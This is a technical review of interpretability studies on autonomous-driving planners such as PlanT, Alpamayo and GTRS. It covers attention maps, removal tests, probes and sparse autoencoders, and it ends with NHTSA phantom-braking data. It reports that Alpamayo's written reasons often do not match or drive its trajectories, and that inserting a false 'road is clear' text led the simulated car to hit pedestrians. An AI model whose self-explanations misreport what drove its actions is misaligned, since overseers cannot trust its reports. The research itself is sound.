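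The methods can disagree a lot. For example, a model might have two layers with one set of weights in each. In the first layer, a lorry's token takes 60% of its mixture from a cyclist's token and the rest from itself, while the output takes nothing from either. In the second layer, the output takes 80% from the lorry and 10% from the cyclist. The last-layer and sum methods both score the lorry eight times as high as the cyclist. Rollout scores it only about 1.6 times as high, because it counts the information about the cyclist that the lorry's token picked up in the first layer.

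### Attention compared with removal

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested all three methods on more than 80,000 scenes from the CARLA simulator, using PlanT 2.0. They deleted each object in turn and counted it as relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2.0 m/s or the path by more than 1.5 m, the noise floors described earlier.

They then ranked the objects by attention score, looked for the first large drop between neighbouring scores, and counted every object above it as relevant according to attention. They tried several definitions of a large drop, with ratios between neighbouring scores ranging from 1.1 to 2.0.

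In one scene from the study, two slow vehicles block both lanes ahead. Deleting either one changes the plan, so both are relevant, but the attention map highlights only the vehicle in the car's own lane. Its recall, the share of relevant objects it highlights, is 50%. Its precision, the share of highlighted objects that are relevant, is 100%. If it also highlighted a parked car that had no effect on the plan, recall would still be 50%, but precision would fall to 50%.

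| Road | Recall with one relevant object | Recall with two relevant objects | Precision when attention picks one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane each way, straight | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes each way, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| One lane each way, junction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes each way, junction | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

These are the best figures for the sum method, but the recall figures use a ratio of 1.1 and the precision figures use a ratio of 2.0, so no single setting achieves both. The last-layer method did worst on both measures at every setting. Rollout had higher precision than the sum method but lower recall.

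With two relevant objects, recall is about 50%, the same as always finding exactly one of them. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that attention tends to fall on the vehicle directly ahead because the expert that PlanT 2.0 learned from sets its speed by that vehicle. On a straight road with one lane each way, no other vehicle is likely to matter, which explains the 98.3%. But attention to the vehicle ahead lowers precision when that vehicle is moving just as fast and requires no response. In one junction scene, attention went to a car that was already leaving the junction and not to a vehicle crossing the planned path.

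The high noise floors may partly explain the low precision. An object that makes the planner slow down by 1.5 m/s (more than 5 km/h) counts as irrelevant, so some of the apparent false alarms may be objects with a real influence below the noise floor. Deleting one car from a queue may also change the plan little, because the next car is only a few metres further on. The recall figures are stronger evidence against attention, since every object they cover changed the plan by more than the noise floor.

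PlanT 2.0 takes a list of objects as input, so each object has its own attention weight. In a camera-based model, an object covers many image patches, and the patches' tokens soon contain information about one another. That makes it harder to tell which object a weight belongs to, but this study doesn't show how much less reliable attention would be in such a model.

### Why an earlier test favoured attention

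The first PlanT paper reported in 2022 that attention was a good guide to relevance. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez explain that this was tested by letting a rule-based expert drive with information about only the object that received the most attention from PlanT, and measuring how well the expert avoided collisions.

This tests whether attention finds the object that a driver most needs to know about, but not whether PlanT's plan depended on that object, because the developers didn't compare PlanT's plans with and without the object. Gupta and colleagues' comparison, in which PlanT's attention matched people's labels fairly well, has the same limitation. Attention could therefore be useful for collision warnings and still be a poor indicator of what changed the plan.

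### Heat maps for images

For models that take images, developers usually overlay a heat map on the picture. It may show attention, or it may be a saliency map, which typically estimates how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output. Removing a whole pedestrian can affect the output very differently from a tiny change.

Heat maps can also be too vague to use. Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, added an ordinary attention layer to ChauffeurNet, a Waymo driving model that takes a drawing of the scene from above. The map highlighted almost everything that might matter, and the model became less accurate. They then limited how much information about the scene could reach the model's planner and supplied the road layout separately. The maps became much sparser and accuracy improved slightly. Sparse maps are easier to read, but a removal test is still needed to show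 whether the highlighted vehicles are the ones that affect the plan.

### How Alpamayo produces its reasons

Alpamayo 1, described in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), outputs reasons for its driving in sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map. A language model takes in the camera images and the car's recent motion and generates a short text, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." A second network then produces the trajectory by starting from random values for acceleration and curvature at 64 moments over 6.4 seconds and refining them in several steps. Each step uses the language model's internal results for the images, the motion history and the text.

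The text can therefore influence the trajectory, but the second network can also get what it needs from the images and motion history directly.

The texts the model learned from explain human driving. For 700,000 video segments, labellers (mostly AI models, but also some people) identified possible causes in the two seconds before a decision, used the next six seconds to determine what the driver did, and wrote a sentence linking the causes to the action. The model therefore learned to write plausible reasons for a human driver's action, which may not be the reasons for its own plan.

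NVIDIA uses a set of rules to measure whether the model's explanation agrees with its planned trajectory. A program turns the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the explanation. The pair scores 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. After imitation learning, a small version of the model averaged 0.62. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the quality of the explanations raised their grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement fell to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85, and it was 0.83 with a further reward for safety.

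The reward for agreement uses the same kind of rule-based matching, so some of that improvement may come from the model learning to satisfy the rules. The scores also lack a baseline for chance agreement. If the texts and the trajectories each mean "carry on" 80% of the time and "slow down" otherwise, unrelated pairs will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

### Does the plan match the text?

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked by hand 150 texts from Alpamayo 1.5 and the trajectories that came with them. They judged 50 of the texts unreliable, 43 of them because they contained a claim about the scene that the images didn't support. One was an instruction to keep a distance from a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 didn't match their trajectories. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent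 ones, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign. They chose the scenes for variety, and one person labelled most of them, so the rates may differ in ordinary driving.

Manalu and colleagues found much less agreement when they looked only at direction. Alpamayo 1.5's text announced a move to the left or right in 155 scenes, and its trajectory ended on the stated side in 71 of them (46%). For AutoVLA, another vision-language-action model tested on a different dataset, the figure was 187 of 202 (93%). But this test judges direction by the sideways position of the trajectory's last point. On a right-hand bend, a car that moves slightly left within its lane still ends up to the right of where it started. Alpamayo's texts often announce such small moves, so the 46% probably understates how often its trajectory follows its text. Yu and colleagues found that their automated checks became more accurate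 when they measured the trajectory relative to the lane.

### Agreement without causation

A model's explanation can match its trajectory every time without affecting it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, points out that some models produce both the explanation and the trajectory from the same visual features. Those features are a shared cause, like the crossing in the mailbox example.

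Suppose a car is slowing down for a red light. The language model detects the light and writes that the car should stop. The trajectory network also plans to stop, but only because the car is already slowing down. The two outputs agree, but the trajectory would have been the same even if the text had been about a fire hydrant.

A result in *Lost in Fog*, by two NVIDIA researchers (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), has the same problem. *Lost in Fog* degraded Alpamayo 1's camera images with noise, fog or changes in brightness, and made 15,968 comparisons. The trajectory shifted 5.3 times as much when the model's explanation also changed as when it stayed the same. A changed explanation is therefore a useful warning sign. But a badly degraded image can alter the explanation and the trajectory independently, so the result doesn't show that the explanation caused the shift.

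### Changing the text and keeping the images

Researchers can test for causation by replacing only the text. Manalu and colleagues did this with four models. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, because any rewording might shift the trajectory slightly. The table shows the average remaining shift in metres and, for comparison, the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced with dots | Decision rewritten to a different one | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
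|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo 1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

The presence of text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than its content did. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the text's meaning, but even the largest effect was about a fifth as large as that of blanking the cameras. Deleting the text changed the model's trajectory no more than paraphrasing it did. The model can evidently produce much the same plan without the text, but false text can still mislead it.

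*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reached similar conclusions about ORION and Alpamayo 1.5 with experiments in CARLA. ORION's text usually matched its actions, and changing the text could change the plan, but not because of what the text meant. Inserting a text that had accompanied braking reduced the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.437 m on average. The same words shuffled into nonsense reduced it by 0.429 m, and repeating the single word "depicts" reduced it by 0.846 m.

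Alpamayo 1.5's text matched its actions less often but had a clear effect on them. When the researchers repeatedly inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, the model drove 20.1 m less over 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. When they inserted a false statement that the road was clear, the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. Without the statement, it stopped every time. The same statement had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

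Nguyen, Guo and colleagues warn that these effects are probably upper bounds, because Alpamayo learned from real streets and its vision may work less well in CARLA. Their results still show a trade-off, because text that affects the plan is more informative about it but can also cause a crash if the text is wrong.

Two other studies found that written reasoning had less influence on planning. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons and its trajectory didn't change, but they tried this on only one scene. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of several driving models with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning made little difference to planning scores, while leaving out the car's own motion and route information lowered them a lot. They propose that the reasoning is a by-product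 of training. But a model trained without text may learn to plan in another way, so this comparison can't show whether a model that writes reasons uses them.

### Reasons that never appear in the text

When Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named as its reason, the model's new explanation consistently stopped citing that object, even when the trajectory barely changed. But the new explanation didn't always match the trajectory. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would move right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

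Asking direct questions about the scene may not help either. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models which objects affected the car and which were visible but irrelevant. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing, yet it had the fourth most accurate trajectories. Its score may be low partly because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with trajectory error (−0.1), although with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

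None of these experiments tests whether an object can affect the plan without being mentioned in the text, which is the case that matters most for objects that drivers ignore. To test this, researchers would have to erase the unmentioned objects too. Alpamayo's training makes such omissions likely, because labellers explained what human drivers did and would rarely give a fire hydrant or other roadside fixture as the reason for slowing down. If the model learned to slow down for one anyway, its text would probably give a more ordinary reason.

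## What does the model represent inside, and why can that differ from what its behaviour shows?

A removal test shows whether the plan depends on an object, but not how the network processes the object to produce the plan. A network encodes an object if some activation pattern occurs when that kind of object is present and not otherwise. It uses the object if the plan depends on what the network took from the object's pixels. A network can do either without the other.

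| Encoded as an object? | Used? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One pattern occurs only for red lights, and the plan stops because of it |
| Yes | No | One pattern occurs only for stop signs, but the plan is the same without it |
| No | Yes | Bollards darken the right edge of the picture, and the plan shifts away from any dark edge, including a hedge or a shadow |
| No | No | A litter bin leaves no distinct trace, and erasing it changes nothing |

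In a removal test, the first and third rows look alike, and so do the second and fourth, but the difference matters for repairs. If a planner ignores stop signs because its image network discards them, the developer has to improve the image network. If the network does encode the signs, the fault is in a later part of the planner.

### Equal plans from different networks

Suppose one planner stops whenever the light is red, and another stops whenever the car ahead has stopped. If every red light in the test scenes has a stopped car in front of it, the two planners produce identical plans and get the same score on any metric. Their plans differ when the car reaches a red light with no other car ahead.

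In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) accidentally produced models that drove similarly but differed greatly inside. They shrank Alpamayo 1.5 by removing the parts that seemed to matter least, and compared several ways of choosing those parts. With 24% of the parameters removed, the version made with their own method drove about as well as the best alternatives, but it kept 94% of the full model's score on written questions about driving scenes, far more than any of the others. At 30%, the other versions drove much worse, while theirs held up better.

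They also removed 93.75% of one type of unit from the module that produces the trajectory, and the error on recorded drives hardly changed. An open-loop test can therefore fail to distinguish a network with most of those units from one with few of them.

Robot arms provide a more direct comparison, because researchers can run the same tasks thousands of times. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examines two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, which each succeeded 87.6% of the time on a set of simulated tasks. The researchers recorded a model's activations during one task and copied them into its action module during another. This exposed a difference between the models that their success rates did not show. Leaving out near-ties, π0.5 followed the movements of the first task 99.6% of the time, while SmolVLA did so 78.6% of the time when the researchers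 copied the activations into its corresponding module.

### Decoding a feature

The usual way to find out whether a network encodes something is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from scenes with and without, say, a mailbox, and fit a simple formula that predicts which is which:

$$P(\text{mailbox}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the researchers fit without changing the network. If the probe works on new scenes, the information is in the activations.

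A probe can find information in the activations that the planner doesn't use. Suppose the activations are two numbers. The first measures how close the car ahead is, and the second is 1 if there is a mailbox and 0 if not. If the planner uses only the first number, a probe can still detect mailboxes perfectly, but they will never affect the plan. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) also warns that successfully decoding information from a model doesn't establish that the model uses it.

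Grant and colleagues found a clear case of this. A probe on the late layers of each language-capable robot model could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. But when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 trials. The models followed the instruction mainly when the scene left the goal unclear.

Information can also be present in a form that the planner can't use yet. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) examined the vector that a driving model's language network passes to its planner. In merging and traffic-sign scenes, a probe could read the route command from this vector after the first layer with 95–98% accuracy, but the planner could produce good trajectories only from the vector in the late layers.

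A probe may also succeed because the information was already easy to read from the input. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore subtracts the score of a second probe, fitted to the raw input, when testing what a model represents about surrounding vehicles. In a model trained on only 100 scenes, the difference between the two scores had little to do with how close a vehicle would later come to the car. Training on more scenes helped the model filter out clearly irrelevant vehicles, but the model still did not single out the ones that would come closest. This is some of the most direct internal evidence about irrelevant road users, though it doesn't cover roadside objects.

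Failing to decode an object from a model's activations is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Panda and colleagues applied the logit lens, a tool that converts activations inside the network into probabilities for words, to Alpamayo 1. The probability of the word for an erased object fell by only about 0.00001, and the probability of "bus" rose after they erased the bus. They conclude that the model has no word-like concept of an object at any layer, but the activations for image patches don't have to correspond to the model's vocabulary, and a probe fitted to them might still detect the bus.

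### An obstacle that is encoded but hardly used

The best evidence of this in a driving model comes from Cercola and colleagues, who compared simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane. They fitted a linear probe to Alpamayo 1.5's visual activations and tested it at locations not used for fitting. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the probe scored the one with the obstacle higher 99.8% of the time. Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 m ahead, the driving model produced plans that ran into it.

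The model did react to the obstacle. When the obstacle was 8 m away, most of the model's plans braked almost to a stop, but too late. In a closed-loop test where a vehicle ahead stopped, the car drove about 2 m/s slower than when the vehicle kept moving, but it still hit the vehicle in 13 of the 24 scenes where it had to brake. So the model encodes the obstacle, but this has too little influence on the plan.

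Cercola and colleagues then checked whether the trajectory module could produce a safe plan at all. At each step of the module's refinement, they added a push away from the obstacle, without changing any of the network's weights:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\, v(x_k) - \eta_k \nabla E(x_k)$$

The first two terms are the model's ordinary refinement of the plan $x_k$. $E$ is large when the plan enters the obstacle, so the last term moves the plan away from the obstacle, with strength $\eta_k$. Supplying the obstacle's exact position reduced the share of plans that ran into it from 58.1% to 14.5%, and eliminated the collisions in the 24 closed-loop scenes.

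They also read the obstacle's position from the model's own visual activations. Using that position cut the share of plans that hit the obstacle at new sites from 65.0% to 11.7%, close to the 6.0% achieved with the exact position. The model therefore contained nearly all the information it needed for a safer plan, and its trajectory module could produce one. However, the readout had to be trained for this task, and the researchers warn that recognising a hazard in unfamiliar surroundings remains unsolved.

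### Traffic signs in the encoder

In a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, the students make a similar claim about traffic signs. They tested RAP, an end-to-end planner, by inserting stop signs, school-zone signs and speed-limit signs into its camera images. At every speed they tried, the traffic signs moved the planned path no more than a sign unrelated to traffic did.

The students then compared the output of RAP's image encoder with and without a traffic sign. They used principal component analysis to reduce the activations at each point of the image to a few numbers, which can be shown as colours. The two colour maps were visibly different, and the students concluded that the encoder captures the signs but the planner doesn't act on them. They attributed this to RAP's training, which relies on simplified renderings that leave signs out.

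The explanation is plausible, and the students had a control, so there is good evidence that the response was missing. The evidence for encoding is weaker. Almost any change to a picture changes the encoder's output, so different maps show only that the encoder registered something, perhaps just a patch of red. A better test would be whether a probe can distinguish a stop sign from a round advertisement of the same size and colour.

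The students' argument about pedestrians has a similar gap. At 3 m/s, RAP planned to stop in 48.6% of scenes with an inserted jaywalking pedestrian. When the students changed the acceleration input so that the car appeared to be braking at 2 m/s², the figure rose to 96.5%. They conclude that perception isn't the cause of the failure to stop. But a car that keeps braking at that rate from 3 m/s stops in a second and a half whether or not anyone is in the road. The result therefore shows that RAP can plan a stop, but not that it had detected the pedestrian.

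### Following an erased object through Alpamayo 1

Panda and colleagues looked inside Alpamayo 1 with the same pairs of pictures they had used for their removal test. A picture passes through a vision encoder with 27 blocks, then a language model with 36 layers, and finally the trajectory module. At each stage they compared the activations for the original picture, $h$, with those for the edited one, $h'$:

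$$\delta = 1 - \frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If they point the same way, $\delta$ is 0.

In the language model, the curves stayed flat up to layer 15 and then separated by type of object. At the tokens covering the erased object, $\delta$ reached about 0.06 (an angle of 20 degrees) for buses and about 0.02 for trucks, but stayed near zero for cars and bicycles. Erasing a bus also changed the tokens for the rest of the picture. Panda and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model reinterprets the surroundings when a large vehicle disappears.

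A missing object must change the model's vectors before layer 15, because the picture enters the language model at the first layer, and a difference that is absent there can't appear later. The early vectors probably have a large component in common, which keeps the angle between them small even when the rest differs. The curves show where the difference becomes large relative to everything else in the vector.

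The figures for the vision encoder have a more basic problem. They are about −0.0000001 for every type of object, but $\delta$ can't be negative because a cosine can't exceed 1. A value of that size is typical of the rounding error from comparing two identical vectors, though Panda and colleagues interpret the minus sign as evidence that the repainted area is more consistent with itself. If the encoder's output had been identical, nothing after it could have responded to the edit, so the comparison probably missed the patches that changed.

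### Four patterns from two medians

For each erased object, Panda and colleagues then measured two quantities. The first was $\delta$ at the last token before the trajectory module starts, which they call the handoff. The median $\delta$ there was 0.0002, an angle of about one degree. The second was how much the erasure changed the distance between the model's best trajectory and the human driver's path. They split the cases at the median of each quantity and named the four resulting groups.

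| | Small change in output | Large change in output |
|---|---|---|
| **Small change at the handoff** | Transparent, 33.1% | Silent, 16.9% |
| **Large change at the handoff** | Decoupled, 16.9% | Coupled, 33.0% |

In this account, a coupled removal changes both the model's internal representation and its plan, while a transparent one barely changes either. A decoupled removal changes the internal representation, but the effect is suppressed before it reaches the plan. A silent removal changes the plan without showing up at the handoff.

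The four groups in the table aren't evidence of four mechanisms, because dividing any two measures at their medians produces four such groups. If the measures were unrelated, each group would hold about 25% of the cases. Half the cases must fall on each side of each median, so one percentage fixes the other three. The table's single finding is therefore that the two measures fall on the same side of their medians in 66% of cases instead of 50%. This link is real and useful, and would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 if both measures were normally distributed.

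Noise alone would put some cases in the silent and decoupled groups. The second number is especially noisy because it depends on whichever sampled trajectory is closest to the human path. Elsewhere in the paper, Panda and colleagues reject such measures because they mix sampling noise with influence. The second number can also miss large changes. If the plan moves from one metre left of the human path to one metre right of it, the change counts as zero because the distance is the same.

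They also report that the trajectory module amplifies changes at the handoff, by a factor of 115 to 180 on average and by more than 1,000 in some silent cases. These ratios are large partly because their denominators are tiny. Silent cases are defined by a small change at the handoff and a large change in output, so their ratios have to be extreme. The choice of $\delta$ as the measure also makes the ratios larger, since an angle of 0.02 radians gives a $\delta$ of only 0.0002. Dividing by the angle instead would make a typical ratio about a hundred times smaller. Unless both runs start from the same random values, the output would differ even with no change at the handoff, and the ratio would be infinite.

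### What the trajectory module reads

The silent cases make sense because the trajectory module gets information from more than the handoff token. *Alpamayo-R1* describes the module as drawing on the language model's results for the whole input and the text. Kim and colleagues add that each of the module's layers reads everything the matching layer of the language model has stored. They describe Alpamayo 1.5, but Nguyen and colleagues note in *VLADriveBench* that the two versions share an architecture.

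The sequence has 3,006 tokens and the language model has 36 layers, so the module can read more than 100,000 stored entries. Erasing a pedestrian can therefore affect the plan through the entries for the pedestrian's patches while leaving the last token almost unchanged. Panda and colleagues are right that the handoff is not a bottleneck, though this already follows from the design.

They may even have measured a vector that the module never receives. The model computes each layer's stored entries from the vector that enters that layer, so only the part that generates text uses the vector that leaves the last layer. For this reason, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the last layer of a robot model with a similar design.

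Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that the information is spread out. They estimated how much removing each part of the language model would worsen the trajectory. In the late layers, the parts that mattered for the trajectory drew on image, text and motion-history tokens, while those that mattered for the explanation drew mostly on text. This fits the finding that Alpamayo's explanations can be inconsistent with its plans.

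Activation patching could show which entries carry an object's influence. As *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) explains, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and check how much the output changes. With Alpamayo, they could take the entries for a bus's patches from the original picture and put them into the run without the bus. If the plan moves back, those entries influence it. Each location needs its own run, so a full search takes a lot of compute. Panda and colleagues only compared activations, and they acknowledge that this can't identify which computations cause the change in the plan.

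Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations while a real robot arm picked up an object, then moved the object 10 to 15 cm and copied the activations back into the model. The arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials. Without the copied activations, it went to the object's new position. The copied activations evidently represented a movement to a place rather than a concept of the object, which nobody could have learned from watching the arm succeed.

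### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can detect only the features that researchers think to test for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that produces a list of candidate features without researchers having to specify them first.

A single unit in a network rarely has just one meaning. The same unit may be active for brake lights, brick walls and left turns, because a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction across many units.

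Suppose a planner describes each moment with a vector $x$ of 384 numbers, as the small single-camera model built by Gagvani and colleagues does. The autoencoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix to get a score for each of its features. It keeps the 24 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any that are negative. Then it tries to rebuild the original vector from the few that remain:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)\bigr), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

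Training adjusts the two matrices until $\hat x$ is as close to $x$ as possible. With only 24 features available for each scene, the autoencoder reconstructs $x$ best if each feature stands for something that recurs.

People then name a feature by looking at the scenes in which it is most active. They can test the name by raising the feature's value (steering) or setting it to zero (suppression), rebuilding the vector, and letting the planner continue from there.

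An autoencoder never rebuilds a vector perfectly, and small errors can be serious. Jin and colleagues inserted an autoencoder into OpenVLA, a robot model. At one layer it preserved 99.9% of the variance in the activations, yet the model's success rate fell from 68% to zero. They suggest this happened because OpenVLA picks each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and the errors build up. Another robot model, which outputs continuous movements, lost almost no performance.

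### Steering features in a small planner

Gagvani and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the query, the vector from which their model computes candidate trajectories. The autoencoder had as many features as the query has dimensions (384), so it couldn't separate out more than that.

Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, which matched slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. From these groups alone, the researchers could identify the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. The route instruction is one of the inputs that the query starts from, which makes this accuracy less surprising.

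They therefore measured how much of the features' variation comes from the camera. They ran 9,000 images through the model, each with all three route instructions and with two motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving at about 6 m/s.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route instruction | 26.1% |
| Motion history | 24.0% |
| Instruction and history in combination | 16.9% |
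| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with either or both of the others | 18.5% |

A feature that responds to a red light only when the car is moving would add to the last row. The image therefore contributes to about a third of the variation, and the other two thirds would be the same whatever street the camera showed. The exact shares depend on the inputs chosen. For example, a wider range of speeds would raise the share for motion history. The shares also describe variation in the features, not in the plan.

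Next, the researchers edited the images to turn green lights red or add stop signs or pedestrians, and noted which features changed. Separately, they amplified each of those features and measured whether the model planned to brake harder. If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, amplifying it should increase braking.

The direction was as expected in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between the size of a feature's response to the edit and the size of its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues call the alignment consistently positive, though they add that some visually responsive features don't translate cleanly into braking. Both results are weak enough that a feature's response to a red light is a poor predictor of how the planner uses that feature.

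Part of the mismatch may come from the method. The researchers steered each feature in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active, not in the scenes they had edited. Amplifying one feature while the others stay the same can also produce a vector that never occurs in normal driving.

They also compared steering with ordinary correlations, which people rely on when they name a feature after its top scenes. For 270 features, they checked whether amplifying the feature increases the property of the plan that it usually accompanies.

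| Property of the plan | Direction matches | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways displacement | 59.7% | 0.686 | 0.349 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.434 | 0.368 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.289 | −0.025 |

For curvature, a feature's correlation in ordinary driving had the opposite sign to its causal effect more than half the time. The feature with the most reliable effect on braking could also be misread. Amplifying it made the car brake harder, but it belongs to the group for fast straight driving, and the scenes that most activate this group involve slightly less braking than average. Someone who named the feature after those scenes might call it a cruising feature.

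One of their results suggests that the query contains information that the planner fails to use. They trained a small add-on to correct the planner's scores for its candidate trajectories. The add-on reduced the average error of the chosen trajectory by 3.44% when it read the features and by 2.74% when it read the original query. The planner scores its candidates from that same query, so at least some useful information was already available to it.

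None of this concerned irrelevant objects. In one edit, the image editor put a pedestrian on the pavement, well away from the car's path. Gagvani and colleagues count this as a failure of their editing process, but a test of responses to irrelevant objects would need many such edits.

### The car ahead and the traffic light

Motzkus and Bernhard applied sparse autoencoders to larger planners, mainly GTRS, which rates thousands of candidate trajectories and picks the best. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the rating, such as collisions, progress and obeying traffic lights, so researchers can trace a feature to a particular part of the rating.

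Several features were active when a vehicle was ahead. The researchers tested what each feature does by replacing its value with its average and measuring how much each output changed. One of the car-ahead features, number 58, influenced the traffic-light score. They suggest that GTRS learned this because a car close in front often means a junction or a red light. This is the same kind of shortcut as the mailbox near the crossing, and the researchers found it by examining the model's internal features.

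The link may be partly sensible. A car stuck behind another can't run a red light, so a vehicle ahead is a fair reason to expect compliance. The link's strength is also uncertain, because Motzkus and Bernhard keep a connection if it is strong compared with the strongest one for the same output. If an output barely varies, even a weak connection can be kept. The traffic-light score probably varies little, since GTRS obeys traffic lights in 99.87% of their test scenes and the score is at its maximum whenever there is no light.

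They then suppressed three features and ran the planner on NAVSIM again. They chose feature 177 because it lowered several of the scores, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely related to feature 177. They left feature 58 active.

| Measure | With autoencoder | With three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
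| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524, so the net gain over the original is 0.069. This is a large improvement for a change that needs no retraining, and it shows that the three features affect the choice of trajectory. But the experiment provides no evidence about the traffic-light shortcut, because the feature involved stayed on and the compliance score was already at its maximum.

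It also doesn't show that the researchers found and removed a mistaken concept, because they chose the three features for their effect on the scores, not for what the features represent. The planner became more cautious and covered less ground, and a general preference for slower trajectories might have produced much of the same gain. Suppressing different features, chosen to reduce progress by the same amount, would help check this.

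If suppressing a feature has no effect, that isn't conclusive either. In Grant and colleagues' robot models, removing a single feature changed nothing in 28% to 92% of the concept and task combinations they tried, probably because several features carried the same information, as with the two red lights.

*Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a training method that turns down autoencoder features if they lean towards types of object that are irrelevant to driving. Its scoring rule always marks half of the features as leaning that way, whatever the real proportion. A removal test before and after training would show whether the plan depends less on those objects.

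### Internal evidence in an audit

A behavioural audit examines only a model's inputs and outputs, so internal evidence can help locate the cause of a failure it finds. An audit of Alpamayo 1.5 would show that the car hits obstacles, and a developer might respond by collecting more pictures of obstacles. Cercola and colleagues' probe suggests that this would not help, because the model already encodes the obstacle and the problem is how that information influences the plan.

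Internal evidence can also suggest what to test. Nobody would think to check a planner's traffic-light score against every other object in the street. Once feature 58 is known, the obvious test is to show the planner a red light with no car ahead and, separately, a stopped car with no light.

The roadside fixture that ranked above a pedestrian in Alpamayo 1 is a good candidate for this kind of work. If reruns confirm that the plan responds to the fixture, there are at least two possible explanations. The network may encode the fixture much as it encodes a person, which would be an error of perception. Or it may encode the fixture correctly but have learned to slow down near such objects. Comparing the network's activations for the fixture with those for pedestrians, and then patching them, could distinguish between these explanations. No published study has done this for any object that drivers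 ignore.

Inspecting a model's internals can't yet show that a dependency is absent. An autoencoder leaves part of the activations unexplained, many of its features have no clear name, and the names people assign are poor predictors of what the features do. Even if a developer finds no feature for bollards, a bollard may still shift the plan through a feature for dark edges, or through several features at once. Erasing the bollard from the input and comparing the shift in the plan with a noise floor would detect the dependency in both cases, and the developer wouldn't need to know how the network represents bollards.

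## Have responses to irrelevant objects caused harm on the road?

Erasing a pedestrian moved Alpamayo 1's plan by about half a metre on average, which is far less serious than a crash. But cars on public roads do sometimes brake hard with nothing in their way, known as phantom braking, and other vehicles have hit some of them from behind. The cases in US government records show how a false response can affect surrounding traffic, but most involve software that wasn't end-to-end, so they can't establish that learned planners cause more false responses.

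### What the regulator investigated

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigates suspected defects in two stages. It starts with a preliminary evaluation. If the problem seems serious enough, the agency upgrades the evaluation to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. The table gives the agency's latest published figures.

| Vehicles and system | Reports | Crashes | Reports of injury | Status |
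|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, driver assistance | About 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed June 2026 without a recall |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, emergency braking | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 47 | 93 | Upgraded April 2024, no known recall |
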